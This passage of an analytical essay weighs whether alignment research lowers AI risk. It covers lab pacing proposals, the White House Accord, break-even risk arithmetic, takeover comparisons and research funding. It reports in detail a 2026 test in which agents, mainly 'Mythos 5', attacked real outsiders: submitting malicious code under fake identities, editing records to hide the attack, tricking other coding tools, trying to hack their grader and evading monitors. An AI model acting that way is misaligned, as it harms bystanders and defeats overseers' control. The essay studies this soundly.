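|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on his blog in early August.

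These signatures are weaker evidence of dissent than their number suggests. Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Most signers therefore took little risk with their employers, although 267 of those on the first day's list withheld their names. The request also required no immediate sacrifice from the companies. But a company that wanted only to look careful would have had safer options than helping governments build a way to slow AI development.

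One of the signers, Jacob Coxon, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In September he left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). He gave up his job to say so, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as public relations. His warning is closer than the statement to what Ellen wanted from safety-minded employees, though Ellen had hoped they would expose particular practices.

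A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Amodei had previously argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. He gave two reasons for changing course. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

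His plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

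Amodei said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study, and he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Critics fear that companies use safety research as an excuse to move fast, but in this case it would be the reason for slowing down.

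The heads of rival companies quickly agreed. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wrote that AI should advance more slowly.

### The White House Accord

Their companies had a chance to act on this seventeen days later, on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

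Gan, whose model of racing companies includes a common limit on capability research, describes the Accord's terms. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team makes sure that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, although according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense later.

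Gan concludes that the companies' four nonbinding promises will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits don't change that, but they could make companies do more safety work, which would lower the risk somewhat. Writing the promises into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed. The model doesn't include audits, so it can't be used to predict how well they will work. Gan also notes that companies don't have to publish the audit results.

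The public presentation of the Accord fits the critics' account well. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in Newsweek. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the message as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

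Amodei reads the Accord more favourably, as a step towards the outside evaluation he had proposed. Six companies accepted some form of outside evaluation within weeks of Anthropic's commitment, which could be an example of the race to the top. But the government brought them together, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. An outside auditor may also see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day.

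The executives may have been sincere two weeks earlier, even though the speed limit is missing. Rivals who agree to slow down their products may break competition law, and Amodei had said that this part of his plan needed government support, which the White House evidently did not provide. Still, the practice that spread most easily reassures the public without delaying any company's next model.

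### Telling reassurance from restraint

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes between safety progress, risk evaluation, and restraint in building more capable systems. The distinction is useful here because a company can do a great deal of safety work and risk evaluation without slowing down.

The most direct evidence of restraint would be a record of how companies use their computing power and when they release models. If a company slows down, the share of its computing power used for capability research should fall, or the time between its major releases should grow. An evaluator working inside the company could report both. Outsiders would also want to know how often a bad test result has delayed a release, for how long, and whether the company would have needed the time anyway. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators will look like reassurance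 rather than restraint unless their findings sometimes delay a model.

To measure how much safety research reassures people, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups of engineers, investors or legislators the same description of an AI company, and tell only one group about its safety research. They could then ask who would join the company, invest in it or vote to limit its speed. Some difference between the groups would be reasonable, since the research may make the company safer. Ellen's worry would gain support if hearing about the research made legislators much less willing to set limits, even when experts thought the research hardly reduced the risk.

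Support for binding rules is better evidence than a voluntary promise, but it is still ambiguous. In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier development. A leading company might favour such a law partly because slowing everyone down protects its lead, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. The motive matters little for public safety, because a limit that binds every company reduces the pressure to race, provided that governments can enforce it.

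The hardest question to answer is what would have happened if the safety researchers had worked elsewhere. Companies might have faced more suspicion and stricter laws. They might also have found other ways to reassure people, such as advertising or promises of economic growth, and released less safe models.

### When safety research makes companies look worse

Some safety work damages the credibility of the companies it concerns. Researchers who look for failures produce evidence that critics and lawmakers can use, as they did in 2026. In a press release titled *STATEMENT* (2026), the congressman Josh Gottheimer pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, and concluded that the country needed "clear, mandatory rules". In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety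 Laws* (2026), published in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI responded to reports of agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these reports "a warning shot to us all".

Ellen's argument therefore applies better to safety research that a company can advertise than to research that gives legislators a reason to regulate it. The same team may do both kinds, for example by developing a method that makes a chatbot behave well and also investigating how the company's agents escaped.

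However, even a warning can improve a company's reputation. In June, before the employees' statement, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which suggested that slowing AI down would probably be good if companies in several countries could verify that the others had slowed too. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) said the company was "absolutely right to issue a warning" and seemed committed to finding a collective solution, but criticised it for understating the risks and leaving out China. A reader could become more worried about AI and also more willing to trust Anthropic to build it.

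Companies can also partly choose which failures the public hears about. They can keep a worrying result from an internal test secret more easily than an attack on another company's computers. If auditors report only to a company's board, as the Accord allows, the board may learn enough to stop a dangerous project, while the public hears only that an audit took place.

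## Is a misaligned AI always the worse outcome?

Someone could accept every side effect of alignment research described so far and still conclude that the research makes the world safer. They could argue that, for any AI system in any job, people are better off if the system is aligned. An aligned system might contribute to an arms race or a coup, but a misaligned one in the same job would bring the same dangers and might also act against its users.

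This is a dominance argument, in which one option does at least as well as the other in every situation, so nobody needs to estimate how likely each situation is. Two further claims strengthen it. The first is that misalignment adds to structural danger. Suppose a navy's AI, told to track foreign submarines, broke into another country's command network because that was the easiest way to find them. The other government would see an attack by the navy and couldn't know that nobody had ordered it. The second is that aligned AI could help rivals get out of a race, for instance by checking that both sides are keeping to a treaty, which neither side would trust a misaligned AI to do.

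How much aligned AI would help with coordination depends on whom it serves. An AI that obeys a government will help it negotiate a treaty, but will also help it cheat on that treaty if ordered to.

### Better brakes at the same speed

Dominance reasoning works only if choosing an option doesn't change which situation people end up in. For example, a car with good brakes is safer at any given speed, but its driver may go faster because of them.

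The reasoning fails in Stafford and colleagues' model, where two rival states hold back from a very dangerous technology but both use a somewhat safer one. It also fails if Nielsen is right about timing, because the aligned AI would then arrive when the world is less prepared than it would have been for the misaligned one.

If developers are already going as fast as they can, as Trammell's reader argued, better alignment can't speed them up and the dominance argument holds.

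When someone plans to use an AI to carry out a coup, everyone else may be better off if the AI is unreliable. Those who consider a misaligned AI the worse outcome can answer that an AI capable of winning a coup for its owner could also win one for itself. Whether that would be worse depends on how an AI dictator would compare with a human one.

### How far would structural risk have to rise?

If alignment does affect how AI is used, the question is how large the effect is. As an illustration, suppose the world faces two independent risks in turn. Misaligned AI may cause a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, a structural cause such as a war between racing powers may do so later.

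If misalignment risk is 20% and structural risk is 10%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Research that halves misalignment risk to 10% raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If structural risk then doubled to 20%, the chance would fall back to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. So in this example the research leaves the world worse off only if it more than doubles structural risk.

In general, if misalignment risk falls from m to m′ and structural risk starts at s, the break-even level of structural risk is

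1 − (1 − m)(1 − s)/(1 − m′)

The result depends heavily on how likely misalignment was to begin with. In the following table, structural risk always starts at 10% and research always halves misalignment risk.

| Misalignment risk before | Misalignment risk after | Chance of getting past both dangers before | Break-even structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 88.2% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 81.0% | 14.7% |
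| 20% | 10% | 72.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 45.0% | 40.0% |

Someone who puts misalignment risk at 50% can accept a fourfold increase in structural risk, while someone who puts it at 2% should worry about an increase of one percentage point. These different estimates probably explain much of the disagreement over alignment research. Casper, for example, would prefer less alignment research and worries more about a few very powerful companies than about a rogue superintelligence.

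A single research project won't halve misalignment risk. For small changes around the 20% and 10% starting points, removing one percentage point of misalignment risk offsets an increase of about 1.1 points in structural risk. A project that lowers misalignment risk by 0.1 points therefore does net harm if it raises structural risk by more than about 0.11 points.

The independence assumption probably makes alignment research look slightly worse than it is. If an unreliable AI can start a war by accident, better alignment reduces structural risk too, so alignment research could have larger harmful side effects and still do more good than harm. The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad.

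### The attack on an open-source project

A test in July 2026 gave reason to doubt that misalignment risk is already close to the top row of the table, even though today's models are polite and usually helpful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise where they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

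UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

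In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running its code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

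The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI's security team had noticed traffic passing through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and shut everything down within about an hour.

The conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going out of bounds. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway.

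UK AISI didn't want Mythos 5 to attack strangers, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) counts "respecting the limits it has been given" as part of alignment. One could still describe the behavior as too obedient, since the model was trying to finish the job it had been given. It remained unclear whether the model had made an honest mistake, because it had called its targets "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them.

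### Did Mythos 5 know its target was real?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

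After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the whole environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments and found none that favoured the maintainer being real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they lacked the details of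 Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

Mythos 5's answers about right and wrong would have reassured an employer who interviewed it, but its actions didn't match them. That should worry anyone deciding how much to delegate. Monitoring might not have helped much. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour, because the reasoning it read made the attack look legitimate.

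To test whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
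| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, possibly because they are better aligned. But they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when that model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome.

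GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. UK AISI tested the model before its public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more such attacks than from OpenAI's earlier models. That the release still went ahead suggests that misalignment of this kind wasn't much of an obstacle, in which case fixing it would mostly be a gain. The release doesn't show that OpenAI was reckless, because AISI had disabled the filters designed to block these attacks.

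Known incidents are still rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious.

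These results are compatible with a 2% chance of catastrophe as well as a 20% chance, so they can't be used to estimate it. But they make it hard to argue that ordinary training has already dealt with misalignment. They also support the claim that misalignment adds to structural risk, because software run by a British government body attacked members of the public without anyone in government intending it. The same kind of unintended attack could happen between two countries that already distrust each other.

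### Does safety only make the fall higher?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. The bystander should refuse, because a fall now will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her.

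Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that nobody should make AI safer. A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

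This goes further than risk compensation, because it doesn't require developers to react. If AI becomes more powerful every year regardless, a measure that only postpones the first failure will make that failure worse. The dominance argument doesn't cover this possibility, because it compares an aligned and a misaligned system of the same power.

Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask which premise to give up. An optimist would give up the first, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. They also think that each step toward perfect safety takes more precision than the last, while causing damage takes none. AI could help improve safety, but the same abilities could do harm. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it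 would sometimes fall behind, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that failure is certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 1% in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year after that. The chance of there ever being a failure is then less than 10%. If reliability has a ceiling and the yearly chance stops falling at 0.1%, a failure will come eventually, but on average only after about a thousand years. By then, people would have had a thousand years of benefits from AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider it a gamble to weigh such benefits against a final disaster, since powerful AI could also make those years much worse.

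Another response is to reject the second premise and limit the damage, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same difficulties, because undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They make an exception for measures that do both. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. What AISI is doing after the July incident is partly similar. It is adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent while it works, which should both prevent attacks and contain those that begin.

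Others object that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the objection with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but point out that an early AI disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, as if blowing up the village might save the town.

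This makes their argument most persuasive as a point about warnings. If Mythos 5 had behaved perfectly in July, AISI would have learned nothing and might have kept giving more capable agents open internet access. But nobody died in that incident, so by the philosophers' definition it wasn't a failure, and AISI still learned from it. Researchers also don't have to leave known faults in place and wait for an accident, because they can look for faults deliberately, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in simulations where no outsider was at risk.

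### Nearly aligned

People who study suffering risks think some outcomes could be worse than human extinction, which most comparisons between aligned and misaligned AI treat as about the worst possible. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines suffering risks as outcomes that would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

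Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with completely alien goals. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create minds. One that cared about minds but had slightly wrong goals might create enormous numbers of them in misery.

In his simplest example, which he hopes is unrealistic, programmers give an AI a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses the sign. The AI then tries to bring about whatever people most want to avoid. In a somewhat more plausible example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. The suffering would be much less intense than in the first case, because the AI isn't trying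 to cause it.

Small errors of this kind happen between people. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. The staff member who replied later said he had meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Either a correct reply or an obviously garbled one would have prevented this.

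Tomasik concludes that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. Neither extreme produces an AI whose goals almost match human values, because with no research the goals are unrelated to those values and with perfect research they match exactly. More research reduces the risk only after the peak, and nobody knows where the peak is.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will contain only a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that wanted to prevent suffering could remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed would create the maximum. By this calculation, giving an AI this goal would be expected to do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim that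 concern about suffering is harmful overall.

He also thinks it isn't obvious that near misses carry more total suffering risk than the alternatives. A nearly aligned AI might still avoid causing the worst forms of agony, while a paperclip maker might simulate suffering creatures whenever that was useful. To people worried about near misses, he recommends research aimed at preventing them, instead of pushing for more or less alignment research in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* also counts this research among the more robust approaches.

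If a world full of suffering is worse than an empty one, a single possible near miss is enough to refute the claim that misaligned AI is worse in every case. But we can infer much less from it about what to expect on average. Near misses are also most dangerous when an AI pursues a fixed goal on a vast scale and can't be stopped. If an obedient AI started producing miserable creatures, its operator could notice and tell it to stop.

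### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

Better alignment could make an AI less likely to seize control of the world but a person more likely to, so it matters which would be worse. It seems natural to prefer the person, who at least has human values.

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a takeover by misaligned AI is always worse than one by humans. People regularly fall short of their own moral standards, and they have learned through evolution and experience that selfishness can benefit them. Current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and developers can choose training data that encourages good behaviour. Anyone who manages to take over the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, narcissistic or manipulative.

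Davidson acknowledges that training AI to do economically useful work could make it less nice, and the July incident looks like an example. Mythos 5 gave morally decent answers when AISI's researchers asked it about harming strangers, but then harmed strangers, or tried to, when a task required it. Decent answers in conversation are therefore weak evidence about how an AI would use power.

A takeover would also be evidence that the AI's values are bad. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* explains that we know roughly how much people's values vary, but far less about what an advanced AI would want. It might be kinder than the average person, or it might want something that makes no sense to us. An AI that seizes power probably has values near the bad end of this range, which is much wider than the human one.

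Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's values score 0 on average, with nearly everyone between −2 and 2, and that higher scores are better. AI systems average 1 but could plausibly score anywhere from −5 to 7. If both follow a bell curve and only the worst 5% of each would seize power, the average AI usurper scores about −5.2 and the average human usurper about −2.1, even though AI systems have better values on average.

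The numbers could easily be better for the AI instead. An AI with good values might take power because it judged its owners to be dangerous, so a takeover would be weaker evidence that the AI was bad. Obedient AI might let a person seize power without the years of political fighting that have favoured ruthless people in the past, so the next dictator might be closer to average. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay recalled that several people had previously concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. They also noted that many readers had overlooked the word "might" in the title.

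The answer changes the break-even calculation, which treated all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose again that misalignment risk falls from 20% to 10% and structural risk starts at 10%, but that every structural catastrophe is a takeover by a person.

| How bad a human takeover is compared with a misalignment catastrophe | Break-even structural risk |
|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 14% |
| Equally bad | 20% |
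| Half as bad | 31% |
| A tenth as bad | None |

In the last row, even a guaranteed human takeover would be better than the original risks, so no side effect could cancel the benefit of the research. That conclusion holds only for takeovers by people whose rule would preserve most of what matters. In other structural catastrophes, such as the one in Critch's production web story, everyone dies, so they belong in the second row.

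## Which alignment research should be funded?

Alignment research ranges from making a chatbot follow instructions to searching a military model for a hidden loyalty. Even someone who puts misalignment risk at 50% has reason to prefer the projects with the fewest side effects, and a person whose estimate is 2% may still want some of the work done. Several researchers have proposed ways to choose among projects.

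### Critch's scores

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much each helps to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, how much a researcher would learn about that problem by working in it, and how neglected it was. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
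|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability (holding AI systems and their makers to account) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making an AI's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
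| Agent foundations (the theory of decisions and agency) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training many agents together | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Preference learning, which includes RLHF, ranks joint last. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them things. He thought contributions to alignment in general were unhelpful for the same reason, because they bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate international treaties. He still thought people could learn a lot from the work.

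Most of Critch's high scores are for research that could help governments regulate AI. A company can resist a proposed rule by insisting that nobody knows how to comply with it. This is harder if the necessary technique is one year away rather than ten, and harder still if researchers have already published it. Critch also expects AI systems to act too quickly for people to supervise, so that algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account on behalf of large groups of people who disagree. The field of computational social choice studies how to combine such people's wishes.

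Interpretability also scores well because institutions that rely heavily on AI may become opaque to one another, and they will find it easier to cooperate if each can see how the other's systems reach decisions. But Critch warned that he might lose enthusiasm if interpretability research came to serve mainly commercial or military aims. He expected companies to pursue it because it would speed up their own development, and the leading companies now have interpretability teams.

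### Risk reduction compared with usefulness

Guest and colleagues, who wrote for governments and charities, judge a project by how much it reduces large-scale risk relative to how much it makes AI more useful. They don't object to useful AI, but companies already pay for it. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing catastrophes, partly because a company that diverts money from its product loses ground to competitors. Usefulness is also easier to measure than danger, and a company may keep much of the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the risk.

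The paper suggests several kinds of work that might have a good ratio. Researchers could train AI not to seek more power than it needs, or build tools that detect when a system starts behaving in a new way. They could also create "model organisms", models they deliberately misalign to study what goes wrong. The paper's reviewers sometimes disagreed about these examples, so the ratio is hard to judge.

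Side effects and neglect affect the value of a grant in different ways. Let d be the risk that a project removes directly, i the risk it adds by changing how people build or use AI, and f the chance that a company would have done the same work anyway. The grant then reduces expected risk by

(1 − f) × (d − i)

Suppose a method for making chatbots more obedient removes 0.10 percentage points of risk and adds 0.06, and a company would have a 90% chance of developing it without a grant. Funding it reduces risk by 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.004 points. A method for finding hidden goals removes 0.05 points and adds 0.01, and a company would have a 20% chance of developing it without a grant. Funding this method reduces risk by 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.032 points. Both methods reduce risk by a net 0.04 points, but the second grant achieves eight times as much because companies are less likely to do the work themselves.

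Neglect is a reason to fund a project only if the project does more good than harm. If i is larger than d, the grant does the most damage when nobody else would have funded the work. The formula also leaves out how a company uses the money it saves when a charity pays for research the company needed. The company may well spend it on a larger model.

### Four ways a grant can backfire

Guest and colleagues describe four ways support for alignment could increase risk. They worry most that a project will advance AI's capabilities more than its safeguards. For example, one team found a way to let models handle longer texts, and wrote that it could not have done so without ideas from interpretability research. Researchers may also relabel capability work as safety work to win a grant, especially from a large fund with a vague remit. Guest and colleagues want applicants to explain exactly why their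 project reduces risk, and outside experts to challenge the explanation. They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but concede that this will often be a bad idea, partly because it makes findings harder to check.

Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make its chatbot Sydney less aggressive, but Guest and colleagues think the world may be better off because it didn't. Sydney did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems, whereas those methods might fail on more capable systems. They recommend outside audits and clear statements about whether a method is expected to work on more capable AI. They also recommend that companies release models in a way that lets them restrict or withdraw a model later.

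More alignment research could move a system into or out of the "dangerous valley", where its developer releases it too soon, and a funder will rarely know which. Guest and colleagues therefore look to regulation. A government could require licenses for the riskiest models and deny them to any that expose the public to too much danger. Developers could also promise to give away profits above some very high level, which would leave them with less to gain from a risky release.

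The last danger is an obedient AI controlled by people with bad intentions. Guest and colleagues would deny such people access to large computing clusters and protect finished models from theft.

A charity can make an outside audit a condition of a grant, but it can't license models or guard a company's servers. A funder who worries mainly about the dangerous valley or bad principals may therefore do more good by supporting work on regulation and security than by choosing alignment projects more carefully.

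### Which systems become safer, and who gains power

Trammell's advice follows from his model, in which safety work backfires if it makes a developer comfortable with a riskier system. He prefers research that makes a moderately capable system much safer if the developer would have released it anyway, but doesn't do the same for a more powerful system that the developer is holding back out of fear. He favours fields where developers are slow to respond, and methods that developers underrate, because developers will then take less extra risk. He also suggests pushing for policies that combine more safety work with a cap on capability.

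Trammell gives this advice assuming all else is equal, and he notes a reason to do the opposite. Companies already work on the safety of systems they are about to release, so an outsider who does the same may only replace work a company would have done. Research on systems that are years from release is less likely to duplicate other work. The research Trammell prefers can also conflict with the advice of Guest and colleagues, because a well-behaved current model may give people false confidence about the next one.

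A funder can partly avoid this conflict by looking for faults that customers rarely see in current systems, such as Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders. Companies have little commercial reason to look for such faults until one causes an embarrassing incident. Fixing them would make systems already in use safer and may do little to make a stronger model easier to sell.

Nielsen asks whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better at the margin, and he counts most alignment research as strengthening the companies. He admits he can't see a complete path to safety this way, only many small steps. He also expects building capacity elsewhere to bring less money and prestige in the short term than work on AI models.

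Nielsen's test is harder to apply to research that anyone can use than to a government's own testing laboratory, which clearly builds capacity outside the companies. A published method for finding hidden goals helps outside auditors, but a company can also use it to improve its product. Who benefits more depends on who has the computing power and access to use the method. A funder who takes the test seriously could fund the research, pay for auditors' computing power and negotiate their access.

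### Casper's case for halting some of the research

Casper would go further and stop some alignment research altogether. In his 2026 interview with Shapira, he said he was fairly sure he would press a button that halted work on scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), automated alignment research (using AI to do alignment research) and "superalignment" (aligning systems much smarter than people).

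Casper argued that alignment only prevents disasters that a responsible, well-meaning developer would otherwise cause by accident. He cited three scandals from 2025 and early 2026 that he thinks the industry knew enough to prevent by the end of 2023. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, and later let people create images that undressed real people. For every catastrophe that surprises a developer who followed best practice, he expects 10 or 100 that people cause by ignoring best practice or intending harm.

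He also considers alignment an ideal subject for safetywashing, because a company can build whatever it likes and advertise its efforts to avoid unintended consequences without facing questions about its business model or the kind of technology it is creating.

Casper's most serious charge is that alignment research could increase total risk even if companies used it only to make their systems safer. He compared this to the Jevons paradox. A more efficient steam engine burns less coal per mile, but it also makes travel cheaper, so people may travel so much more that they burn more coal in total. Similarly, if powerful AI becomes, or merely seems, less dangerous to build, companies may build and deploy so much more of it that the overall danger grows.

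This is the strongest form of risk compensation. Casper did not estimate its size and said only that he found it plausible that AI is already in this position. The usual objection is that companies are hardly holding back, and it applies to his argument as much as to Trammell's.

Casper exempts research that only removes abilities from a model. He works on keeping downloadable models safe even after someone retrains them on harmful data. A model that doesn't know how to design a pathogen can't help a terrorist do so, even if it is obedient. But his argument about coal also applies here. If developers could reliably remove dangerous knowledge, they would have less reason to keep their strongest models closed, and more people would own powerful AI.

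How much alignment research is worth keeping depends partly on how likely misalignment is. Casper estimates a 5–10% chance of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe, while Shapira estimates around 50%. Casper also thinks developers can align AI well enough in practice if they make the effort. The July hacking test partly supports him, because ordinary care by the testers would have prevented the attack. But their carelessness doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replays.

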